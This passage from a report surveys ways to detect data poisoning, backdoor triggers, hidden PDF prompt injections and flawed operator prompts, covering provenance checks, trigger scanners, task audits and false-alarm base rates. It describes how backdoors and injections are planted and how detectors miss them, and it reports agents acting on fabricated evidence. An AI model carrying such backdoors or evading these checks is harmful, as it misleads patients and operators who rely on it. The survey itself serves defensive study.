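The last step, from stated probability to decision, is the hardest to interpret. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers gave agents fabricated evidence about outcomes that nobody could have predicted. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 points, but their decisions moved by 48. Tampering, as well as badly chosen priorities, can therefore produce a bad decision alongside a sensible probability. The stated probability also depends on how the investigator asks for it. *Confident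 at the moment of action* (2026) cites tests of twelve set-ups in which the method of asking could reverse a comparison of calibration errors half of the time.

A planted dose table and an outdated one could give identical results at all five steps. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to find out who last changed the table, when and why.

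## Detecting poisoned data and misaligned prompts

A hospital that logs every edit to its dose table can find out within minutes who changed a figure and when. Other detection methods examine the trained model, the text entering the prompt, the answers, or the record of past decisions. These methods require different access, and one that detects one kind of failure well can miss another entirely.

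### Checking data before training

A provenance record lists where a document came from, who changed it and when. It often includes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one digit in a dose table changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch reveals the edit. The check needs only the organisation's own files, and nobody has to recognise the false content. But it misses falsehoods that were already in a document when somebody approved it. It also does little for billions of web pages by unknown authors, so it suits document libraries and fine-tuning data better than pretraining text.

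Anomaly checks search a dataset's content for signs of poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Phantom Transfer*. One compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flags examples whose words are unusually common in the suspect dataset. Another has a language model read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and remove every example that matches. Other checks turn each example into an embedding and search for unusual clusters. The word-frequency and language-model checks both stopped standard poisoning attacks, but some poisons survive data filtering. The researchers therefore recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the dataset and the finished model.

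Anomaly checks also discard clean data that is unusual. The researchers set one version of the word count to flag 5% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would remove 2,600 examples from a clean set of 52,000. In medicine, many of those examples could be about rare illnesses, where a model is already most likely to get facts wrong.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Data tracing starts from a wrong answer and looks for the training examples behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's full training data. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, too many to read through for each answer. The system therefore uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically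 by the words that follow it. This lets it look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The main search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn, because the model might have learned the same claim from other pages. The search also works poorly when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and found that, for passages longer than 15 tokens, the search ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A false story that a model retells with a new number, like the 133 arson arrests, could be just as hard to trace. Most users couldn't run the search anyway, because the developers of commercial models rarely release their training data.

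Some tracing methods compare a model's internal activity instead of its words. In the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a program records the model's internal state at the end of the question. It also records how that state would have to change to make the start of the answer more likely. These two records form a list of numbers, h, for each training example and for the wrong answer. The program ranks the training examples by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the wrong answer's:

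$$\text{influence} = \cos\bigl(h(\text{training example}),\,h(\text{wrong answer})\bigr)$$

The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 900 clean examples and 100 false ones. In one experiment the false examples gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium, and in the other they replaced Canada with Korea. Among the ten examples the new method ranked highest, 90% to nearly 100% were false, depending on the model and the falsehood. Six older methods scored between 13% and 98%, and random picks would score 10%. In a backdoor test with 5% poisoned examples, the new method's top ten were all poisoned, while no older method exceeded 24%.

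These conditions were favourable because the false examples all made the same substitution, the datasets held at most 5,000 examples, and the investigator had the model's parameters and the complete fine-tuning data and knew which answer was wrong. Running the calculation on every document in a pretraining corpus would take far more computation.

Different tracing methods can also trace the same error to different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as shared words or internal states, agreed moderately in their rankings. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task. The best way to confirm that a suspect document caused an error is to remove it, retrain the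 model and see whether the error disappears. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but rarely for pretraining.

### Scanning a model for triggers

A company that downloads a model usually gets no training data to inspect, so it has to examine the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for hidden triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to produce text freely, picks out suspicious strings and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied.

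The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that customers can access only over the internet. Microsoft also says the scanner works less well when the planted behaviour varies, as when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code.

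Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour, which makes triggers easier to find. This may help less with models that have been trained for longer. In the October 2025 pretraining experiments, models soon stopped reacting to near-copies of the trigger as they were trained on more clean text.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, so a scanner that relies on leaks would have had almost no evidence.

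In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched a model's parameters for triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two small models. An attacker who knew how the method worked could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Auditing a fine-tuned model task by task

A trigger scan has nothing to find if the attacker has poisoned a whole task, as PoisonForge did with poems. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 such models, it flagged none. Their own audit compares the suspect model with the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it:

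1. The auditor starts with a list of 141 candidate tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. The base model answers every prompt in up to 64 tokens.
2. Both models read the same prompts and answers. At each position, a program compares the probabilities they give to the next token.
3. The program averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages.
4. Both models answer the prompts for those three tasks several times. The program lists words and phrases that recur in the suspect model's answers but never occur in the base model's.
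5. If one of these appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task, the audit reports poisoning and names the task.

The comparison in the second step uses a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the suspect and base models give to token i. D is zero if their probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if the models have no likely token in common.

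Clean fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a large difference is not enough to show poisoning. The poisoned task ranked first in only 12 of the 108 models in the main test, though it was among the top three in 73. The search for repeated content then distinguishes poisoning from clean fine-tuning. In one model, 87% of the poems contained the planted word "Guatemala", which the base model never used.

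The 108 models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of a model's answers on the poisoned task. Attacks on 53 of the models met this threshold.

| What the auditor knew and counted | All 108 poisoned models | The 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
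| Knew the task, counted any score above every clean score | 77 | 53 |
| Knew the task, used the 60% threshold | 64 | 49 |
| Did not know the task, had to name it correctly | 56 | 45 |

The first row shows how well the scores separate poisoned models from clean ones when the task is known, but a real auditor would not know it. The last row best reflects how the audit would work in practice, but its high rate for successful attacks is partly due to the audit using the same 60% threshold that defines success.

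The full audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs. That model's dialogue summaries kept repeating the phrase "make sure". Among another 48 clean models, the audit flagged one or two per run. Without the shortlist, when Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks for repeated content, 21 of the 30 clean models were wrongly flagged.

The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the list omitted the poisoned task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 models as clean and identified a wrong task for the other eight. It was also less accurate when the clean training data covered more tasks. In a test on 12 models, it identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took more than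 three times as much computation.

A company that fine-tunes an open model could run this audit without access to the parameters or the training data. A hospital that buys a finished commercial model usually could not, because it has no base model to query. The planted content in these tests was also limited to a word, a name or a sentence. A model that had learned to play down a drug's risks in different words each time might not repeat any phrase for the audit to find.

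### Screening incoming text

Even a model trained on clean data can receive a tampered prompt. To find hidden text in a PDF, a program can turn each page into an image, read the image with character-recognition software, and compare the result with the text stored in the file. Words that appear only in the stored text are invisible to a person reading the page.

*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a check for hidden text that also looks for suspicious phrases. Its developers ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three (0.092%), all false alarms caused by foreign letters or tiny print that the recognition software misread. The conference's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the published versions or the check missed them. The test therefore measures false alarms but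 not missed attacks.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured both on 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 contained hidden instructions. A detector that used both the text and the structure of the file classified 95.9% correctly in a test with equal numbers of attacked files and harmless lookalikes. PromptGuard, an existing screen, caught few attacks when given only the extracted text, because extraction discards the evidence that the words were invisible. Another text-only detector scored perfectly, but further checks showed that it relied on shortcuts in the test files. A hospital should therefore try any screen on its own documents before trusting a published score.

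Many screens check only whether a text tries to give the model orders, and ignore whether the text is hidden. They therefore miss plain false statements, such as a planted building rule. They are also poor at spotting backdoor triggers because, according to *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), they were designed for a different attack. The extra algebra question in Howard's test would probably pass such a screen too. A check that reported all hidden text would catch it, but would also report harmless leftovers such as invisible captions.

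### Testing the operator's own prompt

Attack detectors don't check whether a prompt asks the wrong question. The prompt that asked whether humanities grants related "at all" to DEI would have passed every detector because it contained no hidden text or commands from an outsider. An operator has to test such a prompt by checking whether it produces the intended decisions.

The most useful test is a set of cases with known answers, which someone other than the prompt's author should write. Matched pairs of cases are especially good at exposing a missing condition. For the blood thinner, two patients could be identical except that one has healthy kidneys and the other has failing kidneys. If the recommended dose is the same for both, the model's output doesn't account for kidney function, regardless of its average score.

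Randomly chosen cases are better for estimating how often the prompt fails. If it gives a wrong decision in a share e of cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If a system makes errors in 2% of cases, an operator needs to test about 150 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails for only one patient in 1,000, the same number of cases gives about a 14% chance. Operators therefore need to include test cases specifically for rare but dangerous situations.

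An operator can test whether a decision depends on a prompt's exact wording by writing perhaps ten versions that mean the same thing and running each on the same cases. If changing "relate at all to" to "have some connection with" reverses many answers, the prompt is too sensitive to wording to use. Even if every version gives the same answers, the prompt may still be wrong, because rewording it doesn't change what is being asked.

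Someone who knows the subject should therefore review the prompt before looking at the model's answers. The reviewer can apply the prompt to a few documents by hand and judge whether the resulting decisions make sense. A hospital engineer who did this with the veterans' contracts prompt would quickly have noticed that it marked internet service for cancellation. The reviewer should also state which kind of mistake is worse, because a triage prompt can't be tested properly until someone has decided this.

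To run these tests, the operator needs permission to run the model but not access to its parameters. The tests can't settle a disagreement about policy. The operator should repeat them after every change to the model, the prompt or the documents, since an update can remove undocumented behaviour.

### Checking answers and past decisions

Some checks run after the model has answered, such as the knowledge-graph check for medical claims or a second language model acting as a judge. Neither needs access to the model being checked, but both can fail to notice when an answer leaves something out. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' outputs. When they weren't told what type of manipulation to look for, most judges missed many true cases and raised too many false alarms.

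The record of past decisions can reveal patterns that no single answer shows, such as the repeated $34 million values in the veterans' contracts. A hospital could also compare decisions before and after a change. Suppose its system recommended a high dose for 40 of 1,000 patients in the month before a new document was added and for 70 of 1,000 in the month after. A rise that large would rarely happen by chance. New guidance or sicker patients could still explain it, so the hospital would need to read a sample of the cases.

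Reviewing past decisions only works if the organisation has saved the prompts, documents, model versions and final decisions. A review can also miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong because of a planted document, a random sample of 100 decisions has less than a 10% chance of including one of these errors.

A complaint gives investigators a much better starting point. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) covers methods that trace a reported piece of bad code back to the training files responsible. In one, a program repeatedly retrieves likely files, examines them and sets aside those it confirms as poisoned, until the remaining files look harmless. An investigator could search a document library similarly after a builder reports a wrong guard height.

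### Why most warnings can be false

Poisoned answers are probably rare, so even a check that does well in a test can produce mostly false warnings, as with the provenance audit of research data. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and a check catches 90% of poisoned answers but also flags 5% of good ones. The share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0009}{0.05085} \approx 1.8\%$$

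Among 100,000 answers, 100 would be poisoned and the check would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 good answers, so only about one warning in 57 would be right.

Tests of real detectors give similar results. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated how two prompt-injection detectors would perform as attacks became rarer. When one input in ten was an attack, 89.3% of one detector's warnings and 81.3% of the other's were correct. At one in 1,000, the figures fell to 7.0% and 3.8%.

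*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in detectors that read the records of an agent's actions. One had a good AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of the records involved an attack, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. Its alarms were correct 11.7% of the time when the harmless records were ordinary, and 3.9% of the time when they were all difficult cases.

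Reducing false alarms makes a check's warnings much more reliable, while catching more attacks hardly helps. If the check in the example caught every poisoned answer, only 2.0% of its warnings would be right. For half of the warnings to be right, the check could flag only about 0.09% of good answers, close to the rate PhantomLint achieved on conference papers. This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks a detector catches when it may flag only 1% of harmless texts. Even 1% would be too high if one text in 1,000 were an attack, since more than nine in ten warnings would be false. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise warns that a modest false alarm rate can make a screening tool unusable.

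Requiring two checks to agree also reduces false alarms. If both had the rates in the example and their mistakes were independent, about 24% of the answers they both flagged would be poisoned, but they would both flag only 81% of poisoned answers. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

An organisation can also use the check where poisoning is more likely. Perhaps one in 20 of the answers that users have complained about is poisoned, in which case nearly half of the warnings about those answers would be right. False warnings do less harm when they send an answer to a person than when they block it, as the building library's citation check did.

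### Matching the methods to the eight cases

| Case | Most suitable methods | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical misinformation in pretraining data | Source checks before training, knowledge-graph check on answers | Wrong doses, omissions and falsehoods that are already common |
| Hidden triggers and poisoned tasks | Trigger scan of the model's files, Localize-and-Detect | Varied behaviour, triggers in ordinary text, tasks missing from the list |
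| False facts that change later decisions | Tests on the real task with a matched control, data tracing | Errors in untested tasks, reworded sources |
| Poisoned building library | Approval and fingerprints before the system indexes a document | A false rule in an approved document |
| Falsified research datasets | Provenance audit, comparison with related data | Careful forgeries on subjects with little other data |
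| Grant and contract prompts | Expert review, cases with known answers, counts of repeated values | Disputes about policy |
| Emergency triage | Local cases with known answers and a stated cost for each mistake | Rare illnesses absent from the test cases |
| Hidden instructions in filings and medical inputs | Comparison of visible and stored text, instruction screens, fingerprints for system prompts | Visible false statements, text that reads like a normal request |

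### The EU requirement

The EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, and this duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The article specifies no test and sets no maximum error rate. An operator's badly worded question would have to fall under the article's more general demands for accuracy and resilience to errors, because it is not an attack by a third party. The duty was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk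 uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
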